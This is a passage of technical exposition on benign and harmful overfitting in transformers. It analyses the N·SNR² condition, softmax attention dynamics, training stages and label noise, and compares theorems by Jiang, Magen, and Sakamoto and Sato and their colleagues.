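These rates hold only while the attention weights are equal. Once ⟨μ₊, v⟩ is clearly larger than the inner products with the noise patches, the gradient also raises the attention weight on the signal patch, which speeds up learning of the signal. If the inner product with the strong noise patch becomes the largest, attention moves to that patch instead. An early difference in learning speed therefore grows during training.

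### The same product in the training times

The two theorems give different training times, and dividing one by the other recovers the condition:

T_harmful / T_benign ≈ [N/(ηεσ_p²d‖w_O‖²)] · [ηε‖μ‖²‖w_O‖²] = N‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d) = N·SNR²

Each training time is the time the network needs to fit the training set by one of the two routes. Suppose it fits every image through a single quantity z, which is either the inner product with the signal or the inner product with the image's own strong noise patch. While z is near zero, it grows at a constant rate c. As z increases, the slope of the loss falls roughly like exp(−z), so the growth rate becomes c·exp(−z), which gives z ≈ log(1 + ct) at time t. A loss of ε requires z to reach about log(1/ε), which takes time of about 1/(cε). This explains the factor 1/ε in both theorems. If we ignore constants and again take w_O to have length 1, c is of order η‖μ‖²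 for the signal and ησ_p²d/N for the noise.

When N·SNR² is 10,000, for example, the signal route is 10,000 times faster than the noise route, up to constants, so the network fits the training set long before it could have done so by memorisation. When N·SNR² is 0.01, the noise route is faster.

### What "sharp" means

Taken literally, the conditions for the two cases overlap, although Jiang and colleagues call the separation between them sharp. If N·SNR² equals 10 for every problem size, then N·SNR² = Ω(1) and 1/(N·SNR²) = Ω(1) both hold, because 10 and 1/10 are positive constants. The benign theorem would then imply that the test loss tends to zero, while the harmful theorem would imply that it stays above 0.1. Both can't be true, so the two uses of Ω(1) must involve different constants. The benign theorem requires N·SNR² to be above some C₁, the harmful theorem requires it to be below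 some smaller C₂, and neither covers the values in between.

"Sharp" therefore means that the same product, with the same power of the SNR, appears in both the benign and the harmful condition. This matters because the largest N covered by the harmful theorem and the smallest N covered by the benign one then differ by a fixed factor, C₁/C₂, however weak the signal is. If one could prove success only for N·SNR³ above 1 and failure only for N·SNR² below 1, the gap would widen as the signal weakened, and at an SNR of 0.01 nothing would be known for any N between 10,000 and a million. Cao and colleagues leave a slightly wider, logarithmic gap, which they draw as a slim grey band in their phase diagram.

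A fixed factor can still be enormous, and the proofs show how large it is in this case. In the first part of the benign proof, the signal has to pull ahead of the noise before attention has moved. The argument works only if

N·SNR² > 60M²C_p²

where C_p = 5√M is the strength of the strong noise patch relative to the others. Substituting gives 1,500M³, which is about 6.1 million for 16 patches. For the 196 patches of a standard 224 × 224 image it is about 11 billion. At the corresponding point in the harmful proof, the argument needs N·SNR² to be at most 4. With 16 patches, then, the proofs say nothing about any value between 4 and about 6.1 million.

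Most of this comes from caution in the proof. The estimate from the starting speeds was 800, and the proof's figure is 7,680 times as large:

| Source of the extra factor | Factor for M = 16 |
|---|---|
| The inner product with the signal must reach 3M times that of every noise patch, not merely exceed it | 48 |
| The bound on noise growth treats each noise patch as if it had all the attention, and leaves room for a steeper loss and for interference between patches | 64 |
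| The bound on signal growth allows for a class with only a quarter of the images, and rounds down | 2.5 |

Nothing suggests that a real transition lies near six million. In the simulations, N is at most 20 and the SNR at most 15.6, so N·SNR² never exceeds about 4,900. The test loss still becomes small in part of that range, which the proof of benign overfitting does not cover.

The strong patch's factor, C_p = 5√M, also comes from the algebra. The proof for the harmful case has to show that, in every training image, the inner product with the strong noise patch becomes at least 3M times as large as all the others. The number of steps the proof allows for this is proportional to 1/(C_p² − 24M), so the argument works only if C_p² exceeds 24M. With C_p = 5√M, C_p² is 25M, just above that limit.

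### How small is the small test loss?

In the benign case, attention learns during training to avoid the noise patches of the training images, but it has not been trained on those of a new image. The proof therefore assumes little about where attention goes on a new image. It uses only the query of the signal patch, which gives that patch a weight of at least 1/(2M). Averaged over all M queries, the weight on the signal patch is at least 1/(2M²).

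The network still classifies the image correctly in the limit, because v has learned the signal so well. By the end of training the inner product of v with the signal is at least log(C/ε) in size, for some constant C, while each new noise patch contributes at most 1 with high probability. Hence

y·f(X) ≥ log(C/ε)/(2M²) − 1

This bound grows without limit as ε shrinks, so the test loss tends to zero, but the growth is very slow. With 16 patches the denominator is 512. At ε = 0.01, the target in the simulations, and with C set to 1, the bound is about −0.99, which does not guarantee the correct sign. It becomes positive only when ε falls below roughly 10⁻²²². The theorem describes a limit, and its proof gives no useful figure for a network of ordinary size. A trained network could do much better than the bound, since the proof ignores every query except one and probably overestimates the effect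 of the noise by a wide margin.

### Test loss or test error

The abstract by Jiang and colleagues describes the condition as separating a phase of small test error from one of large test error, but both theorems are about test loss. The benign theorem still implies a small test error, because a tiny test loss guarantees a tiny test error. The harmful theorem doesn't establish a large test error, because a large test loss doesn't guarantee one.

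The lower bound of 0.1 on the test loss holds because the network's outputs on new images are too small. In the harmful case, the network fits each training image through that image's strong noise patch. A new image has a different strong patch, nearly orthogonal to everything the network has memorised. The signal also contributes almost nothing, because attention has moved away from it during training. With probability at least one half, every patch of a new image has an inner product with v of at most about 1/2 in absolute value, so the output is also at most about 1/2. The loss on such an image is then at least about log(1 + e^(−1/2)) ≈ 0.47. Since these images occur at least half the time, the expected loss is at least about half of 0.47, which is above 0.1.

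The same calculation implies that the typical output shrinks towards zero as d and the width of the query and key matrices grow, which would bring the test loss close to log 2, or 0.69. A network that always outputs zero has this loss, and one that is confidently wrong would have a much higher loss. The proof does not determine how often these small outputs have the correct sign.

It may often be correct. Even in the harmful case, every training step moves v in the right direction along both signals, because every term in the update for the signal has the correct sign. The noise patches of a new image push the output up or down at random, and whether the signal or the noise has the larger effect depends on the dimension d. The theorem's conditions together require d to be at least of order N⁴/(ε⁴·SNR⁴), up to logarithmic factors. In that range, N·d·SNR⁴, the quantity that determines the test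 error of the ReLU network studied by Kou and colleagues, is at least of order N⁵/ε⁴. Their convolutional network would then classify almost every new image correctly, even with N·SNR² far below 1.

This does not carry over directly to the transformer, where attention shifts to the strong noise patch and slows the learning of the signal. The random starting value of v could also outweigh what little the network has learned about the signal. But the theorem does not rule out that a transformer in the "harmful" regime misclassifies very few images. Ruling that out would require a lower bound on test error like the one Kou and colleagues prove for ReLU.

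### Does the transformer need fewer images?

For convolutional networks, Cao and colleagues use N·SNR^q, with q above 2. When the SNR is below 1, a higher power makes the product smaller, so the convolutional network needs more images. The table shows the number of images at which each product reaches 1.

| SNR | Transformer, N·SNR² | Convolutional, q = 3 | Convolutional, q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
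| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 125 | 625 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 8,000 | 160,000 |

At an SNR of 0.1, the transformer needs about 100 images and the convolutional network with q = 3 needs about 1,000. Halving the length of the signal vector multiplies the number of images needed by 4 for the transformer and by 8 for the convolutional network. Jiang and colleagues conclude that this reflects an advantage of transformers.

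The comparison of exponents is correct, but it ignores the constants. With 16 patches, the constant in the transformer proof raises the requirement from 100 images to about 600 million, while the constant in the convolutional proof raises it from 1,000 to about four million, so the convolutional network would need fewer images. Neither constant is realistic, so the theorems can't show which network needs fewer images at any particular SNR. If the signal is weak enough, the requirement with the lower exponent must be smaller. The data also differ, since the convolutional result is for two patches and has no especially strong noise patch.

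It is also doubtful that attention deserves the credit for the lower exponent. In the convolutional network the extra powers of the SNR come from the activation function, which gives the longer vector a head start. The transformer has no such function between the patches and the output. Suppose we freeze its attention weights at 1/M, so that only v can change. The signal and the noise patches then keep their starting ratio of growth rates throughout training, because the steepness of the loss is roughly the same for all images. With 16 patches, one of them strong, the signal's share of the output on a training image is

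N·SNR² / (N·SNR² + 828)

A new image retains only this share of the output, plus a small random remainder. At N·SNR² = 828 and ε = 0.01, the network's output on a new image is half of log(100), or about 2.3, and the test loss is about 0.1. At N·SNR² = 4, the output is about 0.02 and the test loss is 0.68. So a plain linear classifier's transition also depends on N·SNR² and occurs at a similar value. With frozen attention, the signal's share stays fixed throughout training, whereas trained attention moves it towards one or zero, depending on which patch dominates.

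## How does attention come to favour the signal patch?

Attention moves to the signal patch only after the direction v has begun to separate the signal from the noise. Gradient descent then raises the attention weight of the patch that contributes most to the correct answer, and a patch with more attention has more influence on v. If a noise patch contributes more at first, the same feedback favours that patch instead. Jiang and colleagues track this process from random initialisation to the end of training by replacing the three weight matrices with a few quantities for each patch.

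### Queries, keys and value scores

In the main simulations of Jiang and colleagues, each of the three matrices has 1024 × 512 entries, or about half a million. The output on the training images depends on these entries only through their products with the training patches, so one can track those products instead. Every patch x has a query xᵀW_Q, a key xᵀW_K and a value score ⟨x, v⟩, which is a single number. They call the first two "vectorized Q and K" and the third "scalarized V".

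All images of class +1 contain the same signal patch, so they share one query q₊, one key k₊ and one value score V₊. The other class has q₋, k₋ and V₋, and noise patch i of training image n has its own q_{n,i}, k_{n,i} and V_{n,i}. With 20 images of 16 patches, there are 302 each of queries, keys and value scores. The attention scores are inner products of queries and keys, such as ⟨q₊, k₊⟩ for the signal patch with itself. The reduction is exact, and Zhang and colleagues also apply it to adversarially perturbed patches.

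The gradient has a convenient form in these terms. Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of keys to every query, and a combination of queries to every key. For the signal query,

q₊ changes by α₊·k₊ + the sum of α_{n,i}·k_{n,i}

where the sum runs over the noise patches in images of class +1. If β₊ is the coefficient of q₊ in the matching update for k₊, the score ⟨q₊, k₊⟩ changes by

α₊‖k₊‖² + β₊‖q₊‖² + small terms

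The remaining terms are small because the random starting matrices make different queries nearly perpendicular to one another, and do the same for different keys. The signs of α and β therefore determine whether a score rises or falls.

The proof also shows that the lengths of the queries and keys keep their original order of magnitude throughout training. The scores can still grow, because a long query and a long key that start nearly perpendicular only need to turn slightly towards each other to produce a large inner product.

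### The derivative of the softmax

The signs of α and β come from the softmax. Take one query in one image, and let φ = (φ₁, …, φ_M) be the row of its attention weights. The matrix

diag(φ) − φᵀφ

describes how these weights respond to small changes in the scores. Its diagonal entries are φ_j(1 − φ_j), which are positive, so raising a patch's score raises its own weight. The other entries are −φ_jφ_k, which are negative, so raising one patch's score lowers the weights of all the others. Each row sums to zero, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

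This query contributes V̄ = φ₁V₁ + … + φ_MV_M to the output (before the division by M), where V_j is the value score of patch j. Multiplying the matrix by the list of value scores gives the derivative of V̄ with respect to the score of patch j:

φ_j(V_j − V̄)

For an image labelled +1, gradient descent raises the attention scores of patches whose value scores are above the current attention-weighted average and lowers the others. For an image labelled −1, it does the reverse, so the patch with the most negative value score gains attention. If an image's label is wrong, its signal patch loses attention.

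This rule also applies outside the patch model. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives it for transformers trained with the cross-entropy loss, and *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) points out that it holds for any softmax module.

This also explains why Jiang and colleagues require V₊ to be at least 3M times as large as the absolute value score of any noise patch before they let attention change in the proof. A much smaller lead would put the signal patch above the average. But with equal weights, the signal patch makes up only 1/M of the average, so a noise patch with a positive value score could also be above it, and its score would then rise along with the signal's. A lead of about 2M is enough to rule this out in the worst case, and 3M leaves a margin.

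### An example with three patches

Suppose an image of class +1 has one signal patch and two noise patches, with value scores 0.6, 0.1 and −0.1 and equal attention weights. The average V̄ is 0.2. The diagonal entries of the matrix are 2/9 and the others are −1/9, so the derivative for the signal patch is

(2/9)·0.6 − (1/9)·0.1 − (1/9)·(−0.1) ≈ 0.133

The table shows the effect of one large step, with all scores starting at zero and changing by three times their derivatives.

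| | Signal patch | Noise patch A | Noise patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value score | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Attention weight before the step | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Derivative for the score | 0.133 | −0.033 | −0.100 |
| Score after the step | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Attention weight after the step | 0.476 | 0.288 | 0.236 |

Noise patch A loses attention even though its positive value score helps classify this image correctly. It helps less than the average patch, so moving attention away from it raises the output.

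The example treats the scores as numbers that gradient descent can change directly. In the transformer, the size of each change also depends on the lengths of the queries and keys, but the direction is the same.

### How attention and value scores reinforce each other

A patch's value score grows in proportion to the attention weight on that patch, as the growth rates for the transformer showed. After the step in the example, the signal's value score grows 43 per cent faster than before, while the two noise patches' scores change 13 and 29 per cent more slowly. This widens the gap between the value scores, which moves more attention to the signal.

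The derivative for the signal's score has risen from 0.133 to 0.147 even before the value scores change. It falls later because little attention is left to gain. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and the same value scores, it is about 0.012.

The feedback slows memorisation of noise more than it speeds up learning of the signal. Attention on the signal patch can rise from 1/M to at most 1, which speeds up learning of the signal by a factor of at most M (16 in the main simulations). But attention on the noise patches can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and memorisation then nearly stops.

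This mechanism does not identify the signal as such. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) studies a simplified model in which a trainable matrix multiplies the softmax of a trainable vector. Training pushes the softmax towards low entropy, where a few entries receive most of the weight, so concentrated attention is poor evidence that a network has found the signal patch.

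### The three stages of training

The feedback argument assumes that the signal is already ahead, which a random start does not guarantee. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide training into three stages. In the table, w_O has length 1, d_h is the number of entries in a query or key, and the result may fail with probability δ. The end times are measured from the start of training and omit constants.

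| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End time | 1/(ηd_h^(1/4)‖μ‖²) | 1/(η‖μ‖²·log(6N²M²/δ)) | 1/(ηε‖μ‖²) |
| V₊ | overtakes the noise | grows linearly, still near 0 | grows logarithmically |
| Attention on the signal in training images | about 1/M | rises towards 1 | close to 1 |
| Training loss | about 0.69 | about 0.69 | falls to ε |

**Stage 1: the value scores separate.** At the start, all value scores are random and no larger than d_h^(−1/4), and a noise patch may well have the largest one. If attention responded quickly, it could move to the wrong patch. But an attention score changes in proportion to the differences between value scores, which are still tiny. Every patch already has an attention weight of 1/M and the loss already has a slope of about 1/2, so the value scores change at full speed while attention stays almost uniform.

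The signal-to-noise condition determines the outcome of this stage. If N·SNR² is large enough, V₊ grows so much faster than the noise patches' value scores that it reaches 3M times their size. The stage ends once the signal has outgrown the random initialisation, which is why the end time includes the factor d_h^(1/4).

**Stage 2: attention concentrates.** The outputs are still close to zero, so the slope of the loss stays near 1/2 for every image and V₊ grows by a roughly constant amount per step. Let Λ be the gap between two scores of the signal query, the one with the signal key and the one with a noise key from the same image. Two factors determine how fast Λ grows. One is the lead in value score, which is proportional to the number of steps t since the stage began. The other is the attention still left on the noise, which is proportional to exp(−Λ). In each step, then,

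Λ grows by at least about c·t·exp(−Λ)

for some constant c. Multiplying by exp(Λ) and adding up over the steps gives

Λ ≥ log(exp(Λ₀) + c·t²/2)

where Λ₀ is the gap at the start of the stage. The gap grows only logarithmically, but the attention weight on the noise patch depends on exp(−Λ) and so falls like 1/t². Once the first term is negligible, doubling the number of steps adds about 1.4 to the gap and cuts the weight to a quarter.

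The constant c is proportional to η²‖μ‖⁴√d_h/N, up to logarithmic factors. It contains √d_h because wider matrices produce queries and keys with larger norms, so a single step changes the scores more. At the end of the stage, the signal query's weight on each noise patch is at most of order N/√d_h, again up to logarithmic factors. The queries of noise patches in the training images also come to favour the signal patch, with a corresponding bound of N·SNR²/√d_h.

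At this point V₊ is still at most of order 1/log(6N²M²/δ), so the network's outputs are near zero and the training loss is close to log 2. In the limit the theorem describes, attention therefore settles on the signal before the loss falls noticeably.

In stage 3, the loss converges. V₊ becomes large and the slope of the loss shrinks, which slows all further learning. V₊ grows like the logarithm of the number of steps and ends between log(1/ε) and 2·log(1/ε), up to additive constants. Lowering the target ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes training ten times as long but adds only about 2.3 to the lower bound.

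Stage 3 takes up nearly all of training, about 1/ε times as long as the earlier stages together. Even a small remaining attention weight on the noise could therefore cause substantial memorisation over that time. This is one reason the theorem requires d_h to be at least of order N²/ε² times the larger of SNR⁴ and SNR⁻⁴. With d_h this large, the remaining attention to noise is so small that the value scores of the noise patches stay near zero until the end of training. If attention were frozen, these scores would keep growing in step with the signal.

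For N = 20, ε = 0.01 and an SNR of 1, the required d_h is about four million before logarithmic factors, but the main simulations use d_h = 512. The stages also can't be as distinct in a network of that size. In the proof, V₊ is at least 3M/d_h^(1/4) at the end of stage 1, which is about 10 for 16 patches and d_h = 512, but the next stage assumes that V₊ is close to zero. In the simulated networks, the separation of value scores, the shift of attention and the fall in loss probably overlap a good deal.

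The argument so far risks being circular, because the behaviour of the value scores depends on attention and vice versa. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by induction over the training steps. They show that if the signal has gained in score at every step so far, V₊ keeps its lead at the next step, and that if V₊ has kept its lead so far, the signal gains in score again. The induction also shows that the lengths of the queries and keys stay bounded and their unwanted inner products stay small, so the terms left out above remain negligible.

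### When a noise patch gets ahead

If N·SNR² is small, the model instead learns mainly from the strong noise patch in each training image during the first stage. The patch's value score moves towards that image's label and soon rises above the average in every image of class +1, or falls below it in every image of class −1. Attention then shifts to this patch, so the model memorises it faster.

If we swap two of the value scores in the three-patch example, the signal patch has 0.1 and one of the noise patches has 0.6. The signal still counts towards the correct class, but it loses attention because its score is below the average of 0.2. V₊ then grows more slowly and falls further behind. The network can stop learning the signal, although it can never learn it in the wrong direction here because all labels are correct.

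When attention comes to favour the signal patch, the signal query turns towards a single key, k₊, which is the same in every image of the class. If attention favours noise instead, the signal query turns towards the keys of about N/2 different strong patches, one for each training image of the class. Each of those keys and value scores depends on one image instead of about N/2, so for patches of equal length this process is slower by a factor of about N/2.

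The sign argument is inconclusive between the two regimes. With value scores of 0.6 for the signal, 0.5 for one noise patch and −0.2 for the other, the average is 0.3. The signal and the first noise patch both gain attention while the second loses it, and the signal gains only slightly faster than the first noise patch. Which of the two ends up with most of the attention depends on how their value scores continue to grow, and the proofs do not cover such cases.

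Jiang and colleagues tracked these quantities in two small runs with four patches per image, d = 2048, σ_p = 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1 for the strong noise patch. The growth rates at equal attention predict which patch attention should come to favour. Early in training, the ratio of the signal's growth rate to the strong noise patch's is N‖μ‖² divided by twice the strong noise patch's squared length. That squared length is about 2048 here.

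| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training images N | 16 | 10 |
| Signal length ‖μ‖ | 25 | 15 |
| N·SNR² | about 1,950 | about 440 |
| Signal's starting speed relative to the strong noise patch | 2.4 | 0.55 |
| Patch that gained attention | signal | strong noise patch |

In the first run, the signal's scores and value score grew faster than those of the strong noise patch, and in the second run they grew more slowly. The simple ratio of speeds gives the correct order in both runs. The strong patch, with a length of about 45, is longer than the signal in both runs, but in the first run the combined effect of the roughly eight images in each class outweighs it.

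The second run counts as the low-ratio case even though N·SNR² is about 440, because the SNR leaves out the strong noise patch, which in this run is 20 times as long as an ordinary noise patch.

### Why new images are still classified correctly

In the high-ratio case, almost every query in a training image ends up attending to the signal, but a noise patch in a new image may attend to any patch. Every update to W_Q is a sum of terms, each a training patch multiplied by a vector, so it changes a new patch's query only to the extent that the new patch overlaps with a training patch. A new noise patch is orthogonal to the signals and nearly orthogonal to all the training noise, so its query stays close to the one given by the random initial matrix, and its score with the signal key has mean zero.

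The signal patch fares better because it is the same vector as in training. Its query is still q₊, its key is still k₊, and their inner product is as large as training made it. The keys of the new noise patches are close to random, so their inner products with q₊ are rarely as large. The signal patch's advantage is smaller than on the training data, though, because training also lowered the scores of the old noise keys but not those of the new ones.

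By the end of training, the value vector v has a large inner product with the signal and has learned almost nothing from noise patches. When a query in a new image attends to noise, the noise therefore adds little to the output in either direction, and the main effect is to dilute the signal's contribution.

The dilution can be large. Suppose the signal query in a new image of 16 patches puts 0.9 of its weight on the signal, while the 15 noise queries spread their weight evenly. The average weight on the signal is then (0.9 + 15/16)/16, or about 0.115, compared with nearly 1 in a training image. A value score of V₊ = 4.6 gives a training loss of 0.01, but in the new image it contributes only 0.53 to the output, which has the correct sign but gives a loss of 0.46. If training continues until the loss is 10⁻⁶, V₊ reaches 13.8 and the loss on the new image falls to 0.19.

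Concentrated attention thus has a drawback. If the weights were frozen at 1/16, V₊ would have to grow about 16 times as large to fit the training images, but a new image would then receive the same signal contribution as a training image. Trained attention fits the training images with a much smaller V₊, partly by using queries that are specific to their noise, but it also keeps that noise out of v.

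The simulated networks do better than the example. Their test loss falls below 0.2 in part of the range, even though training stops at a loss of 0.01. A test loss that low requires an average output of about 1.5 in the correct direction, compared with 0.53 in the example. Either their attention on new images must favour the signal more than the example assumes, or V₊ must be larger.

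## What happens when some training labels are wrong?

The vision transformer theorem of Jiang and colleagues assumes that every training label is correct, so it does not answer the objection of Magen and colleagues that a test of benign overfitting needs label noise. If a fraction p of the N training labels have the wrong sign, the signal direction v = μ₊ − μ₋ misclassifies exactly those images. A network that fits the whole training set must therefore have memorised about pN images, and one can then ask whether memorising them worsens its predictions for new images.

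Theorists have proved several results for attention with such label noise. Two of them seem at first to conflict, because one shows benign overfitting when N·SNR² is large and the other when it is small.

### How a network fits a wrong label

If an image contains μ₊ but carries the label −1, its output is a₁⟨μ₊, v⟩ plus the weighted value scores of the noise patches. The correctly labelled ("clean") images of the class all increase ⟨μ₊, v⟩ during training, so once v has learned the signal, the first term has the wrong sign for this image. Only the noise patches can then make the output negative. Training can give this image's noise patches negative value scores, and it can move attention away from the signal patch.

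Moving attention to the noise patch makes it much easier for that patch's value score to outweigh the signal. Suppose the image has two patches and the signal patch has a value score of 1. If the signal patch has 90 per cent of the attention, the noise patch needs a value score below −9 to outweigh it. If the signal patch has 10 per cent, a score below about −0.11 is enough. The convolutional networks discussed earlier give both patches the same weight, so the noise term has to be larger than the signal term.

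By the softmax rule derived earlier, the signal patch loses attention on an image with a flipped label and usually gains it on a clean one. But both images contain the same vector μ₊, so with a single query vector q, the signal's attention score ⟨μ₊, q⟩ is the same in both, and any difference in attention must come from the noise patches. A noise patch must score higher than the signal on the flipped image but not on the clean one. This is possible in high dimension because noise patches are nearly orthogonal to one another, so q can favour the noise of one image without much effect on the others.

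### Fitting and generalising after two steps

Magen and colleagues train v and a single query vector, both starting from zero. The query vector is written q here because p is the flip rate. Their theorem sets SNR = c/√N with c at least 6(M − 1), where M is the number of patches. N·SNR² equals c², so it must be at least 36 for two patches and 8,100 for 16. The flip rate must be below an unspecified constant, and d must be at least of order N²/p², up to a logarithmic factor.

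With high probability, two steps of gradient descent then produce a network that reproduces every training label, the flipped ones included. Its test error is at most

p + exp(−√N/2) + exp(−C·p·d/(c^0.1·N^1.5))

for some constant C. New images here have flipped labels at the same rate, so p is the best possible value. The second term is about 0.7 per cent for N = 100 and below 0.005 per cent for N = 400, and the third vanishes as d grows.

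In the first step, all outputs are zero, so the loss has slope 1/2 on every image and every patch has the weight 1/M. Writing η for the step size, the signal part of v becomes

(η/4M)·(1 − 2p)·(μ₊ − μ₋)

up to small fluctuations. The factor 1 − 2p appears because each flipped image cancels the pull of one clean image. Each noise patch of image n enters v with the coefficient ηy_n/(2MN). The query vector stays at zero, because all value scores were equal when the step began.

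On a training image, the signal now contributes c²(1 − 2p)/(2(M − 1)) times as much to the output as the image's own noise patches do. For M = 2, c = 6 and p = 0.01, this factor is about 18. The two contributions have the same sign on a clean image and opposite signs on a flipped one. Because the signal's contribution is larger, after one step the network classifies every clean image correctly, but its prediction for every flipped image doesn't match the flipped label.

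The second step corrects this. The slope of the loss is now at least 0.99 on flipped images and at most 1/(4(M − 1)c²) on clean ones, which is 1/144 in the example. A flipped image therefore affects the weight update at least 140 times as strongly as a clean one, and v quickly learns its noise patches. The flipped images also reduce the signal part of v, but at p = 0.01 they can remove only about 2 per cent of what the first step added.

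Attention also shifts in this second step. On a flipped image, the signal patch ends up with at most 1/(1 + (M − 1)c²) of the attention, or 2.7 per cent in the example. On clean images, Magen and colleagues guarantee the signal patch at least an equal share, 1/M, provided that c stays constant as the problem grows. Without that condition, the guarantee is only about 2.3 per cent in the example. For the argument to work, attention has to move away from the signal in flipped images. It need not concentrate on the signal in clean images, because v has learned the signal much more strongly than any noise patch.

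The theorem covers only the first two training steps and requires a step size within 2 per cent of a prescribed value. Fitting here means reproducing the training labels, whereas Jiang and colleagues drive the training loss below any chosen ε. With smaller steps, the evidence that the model fits images with clean labels before those with flipped labels comes from simulations.

That order can reverse. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that, early in training, networks trained on arithmetic tasks memorise the wrong labels faster than they fit the correct ones. The same happens with a three-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when every step uses the whole training set. The suggested reason is that each wrongly labelled example can receive a larger gradient, which also drives the second step in the patch model. The patch model still fits the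 clean images first because they share one vector that it can learn in a single step.

### The shortest weights that fit everything

Magen and colleagues also consider the max-margin solution, which maximises the smallest y·f(X) over the training set under limits on the lengths of v and q. This solution is relevant to longer training because gradient descent with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, roughly favours such solutions. If N·SNR² is above a constant, d is at least of order N² up to a logarithm, and the flip rate is small, the max-margin solution fits every label. If the limit on q is also large, its test error tends to p as d grows. They prove the same for a second rule, which minimises the total squared length of v and q subject to a sufficiently large margin.

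The earlier comparison of weight lengths, extended to flipped labels, shows where the condition comes from. Suppose attention can pick one patch in each training image, and v must give the picked patch a value score of at least 1 in the direction of the label. If attention picks the signal patch in clean images and a noise patch in flipped ones, v needs a squared length of about

2/‖μ‖² + pN/(σ_p²d)

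If attention selects a noise patch in every image, v needs a squared norm of about N/(σ_p²d). Selecting the signal patch in clean images and a noise patch in mislabelled ones allows a shorter v when (1 − p)·N·SNR² exceeds 2. The proof uses the same idea to show that any solution that directs attention away from the signal in some clean image has a smaller margin than this selection allows.

The first choice also explains why the memorised labels do little harm. Only the flipped images contribute noise to v, so the noise part of v has a squared length of about pN/(σ_p²d). Its inner product with a new noise patch is typically √(pN/d), compared with 1 for the signal. With N = 100, p = 0.05 and d = 10⁶, this inner product is about 0.002.

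For images with two patches, Magen and colleagues prove a converse. If N·SNR² is below a small constant, the max-margin solution still fits every training label but misclassifies at least 1/16 of new, correctly labelled images. Unlike the harmful case of Jiang and colleagues, this result is about actual classification mistakes. The minimum of about 6 per cent is still far below the error rate of random guessing, and the theorem does not determine the actual error rate.

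In their summary, Magen and colleagues call a large SNR "both necessary and sufficient" for benign overfitting. They prove sufficiency for two steps of gradient descent and for the max-margin solution, but they prove necessity only for the max-margin solution with two patches. They do not prove that gradient descent fails at low SNR.

### Training attention alone

When v and q are trained together, it is hard to tell which of them memorises. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, fix v and train only the attention, using a key-query matrix and one trainable query token. They assume that v already points roughly along μ₊ − μ₋, as it might after pretraining. This resembles adapting a large pretrained network by training only its attention weights or a few extra input tokens.

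In the standard patch model, such a network could never fit a wrong label. With v along μ₊ − μ₋, noise patches orthogonal to both signals have value scores of exactly zero, so moving all attention away from the signal brings the output to zero and no further. Sakamoto and Sato therefore use richer images:

- One patch contains the full signal of the true class, plus noise.
- A few weakly relevant patches contain a signal scaled down by a factor r, well below 1, plus noise. One of them, the confusing patch, carries the signal of the other class.
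- The remaining patches are pure noise, which need not be orthogonal to the signals.

A photograph of a dog with a cat in the far background is an example. If r = 0.1 and the strong patch (the dog) has a value score of 1, the confusing patch (the cat) has a score of about −0.1. Even if these two patches share all the attention, the network can fit the label "cat" only when the dog gets less than about 9 per cent of it.

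Their theorem has two cases, both with a small flip rate.

- **N·SNR² grows without bound.** At some point in training, the network fits every clean image and no flipped one, and almost never misclassifies a new image. Sakamoto and Sato call this "not overfitting".
- **N·SNR² tends to zero.** At some point in training, the network fits every label, flipped ones included, and again almost never misclassifies a new image. This is their case of benign overfitting.

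The first case differs from the result of Magen and colleagues, whose network memorises flipped labels at high SNR, because v is fixed here. All images of a class share the signal's attention score, so the many clean images raise it in the flipped ones as well. When the signal is strong, this outweighs the effect of a flipped image's own patches, so attention concentrates on the signal patch and the output matches the true class. The gradient then shrinks even though the output doesn't match the flipped label, because attention barely changes once one patch has nearly all the weight. In the network of Magen and colleagues, v can still fit the noise in the flipped images.

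When the signal is weak, attention on an image with a flipped label shifts in two stages. It first leaves the strong patch, then slowly gathers on the confusing patch. The first stage takes about 1/r times as long as attention on clean images takes to start shifting noticeably, and the two stages together take about 1/r² times as long.

Learning the signal takes much longer. As in the network of Jiang and colleagues, attention scores grow only like the logarithm of the number of steps t. For the signal, Sakamoto and Sato prove growth of at least order

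N·SNR²·log t

with t in the same units. A new image shares no noise with the training set, so attention can favour its signal patch only through this score. The score reaches a fixed size after about exp(1/(N·SNR²)) units:

| N·SNR² | Units of time until the signal's score is of order one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 490 million |

Doubling the number of images at N·SNR² = 0.1 would shorten the wait by a factor of about 150. For r = 0.1, fitting the flipped labels takes about 100 units, so the signal's score lags far behind the fit only in the last two rows.

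However, the theorem assumes that SNR² is at least of order d^(−1/4), so the benign case needs d well above N⁴. Sakamoto and Sato discuss harmful overfitting only in a remark, where they observe that if SNR² is far below d^(−1/2), inner products between random noise vectors outweigh the signal, which makes it hard for attention to select the right patch. This is plausible, but they do not prove that the test error is high, and neither the theorem nor the remark covers the range between d^(−1/2) and d^(−1/4).

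### Is the delay grokking?

Sakamoto and Sato connect this delay with grokking, in which a network starts to generalise only long after it has fitted its training data. Researchers named grokking in 2022 after seeing it in small networks trained on modular arithmetic.

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) set out what a complete proof of grokking has to show. The model must fit the training data early, continue to generalise badly long afterwards, and eventually generalise well. They prove all three for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and show that a small enough penalty makes the delay as long as one likes. They also point out that earlier theoretical work usually doesn't prove all three.

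Sakamoto and Sato's theorem gives a time by which the network generalises, but doesn't prove that the network misclassifies new images before then. It probably doesn't misclassify many, because the fixed direction v separates the two signals from the start and the theorem's assumptions make attention nearly uniform at initialisation. For d = 10¹², the assumptions also require ‖μ‖ to be at least about 30,000σ_p, so the value score of the strong patch is tens of thousands of times as large as that of a typical noise patch. An equal-weight average over a fixed number of patches then has the correct sign for almost every new image before any training. Attention on new images does take exponentially long to concentrate on the signal patch. This should lower the test loss, but the test error has little room to improve.

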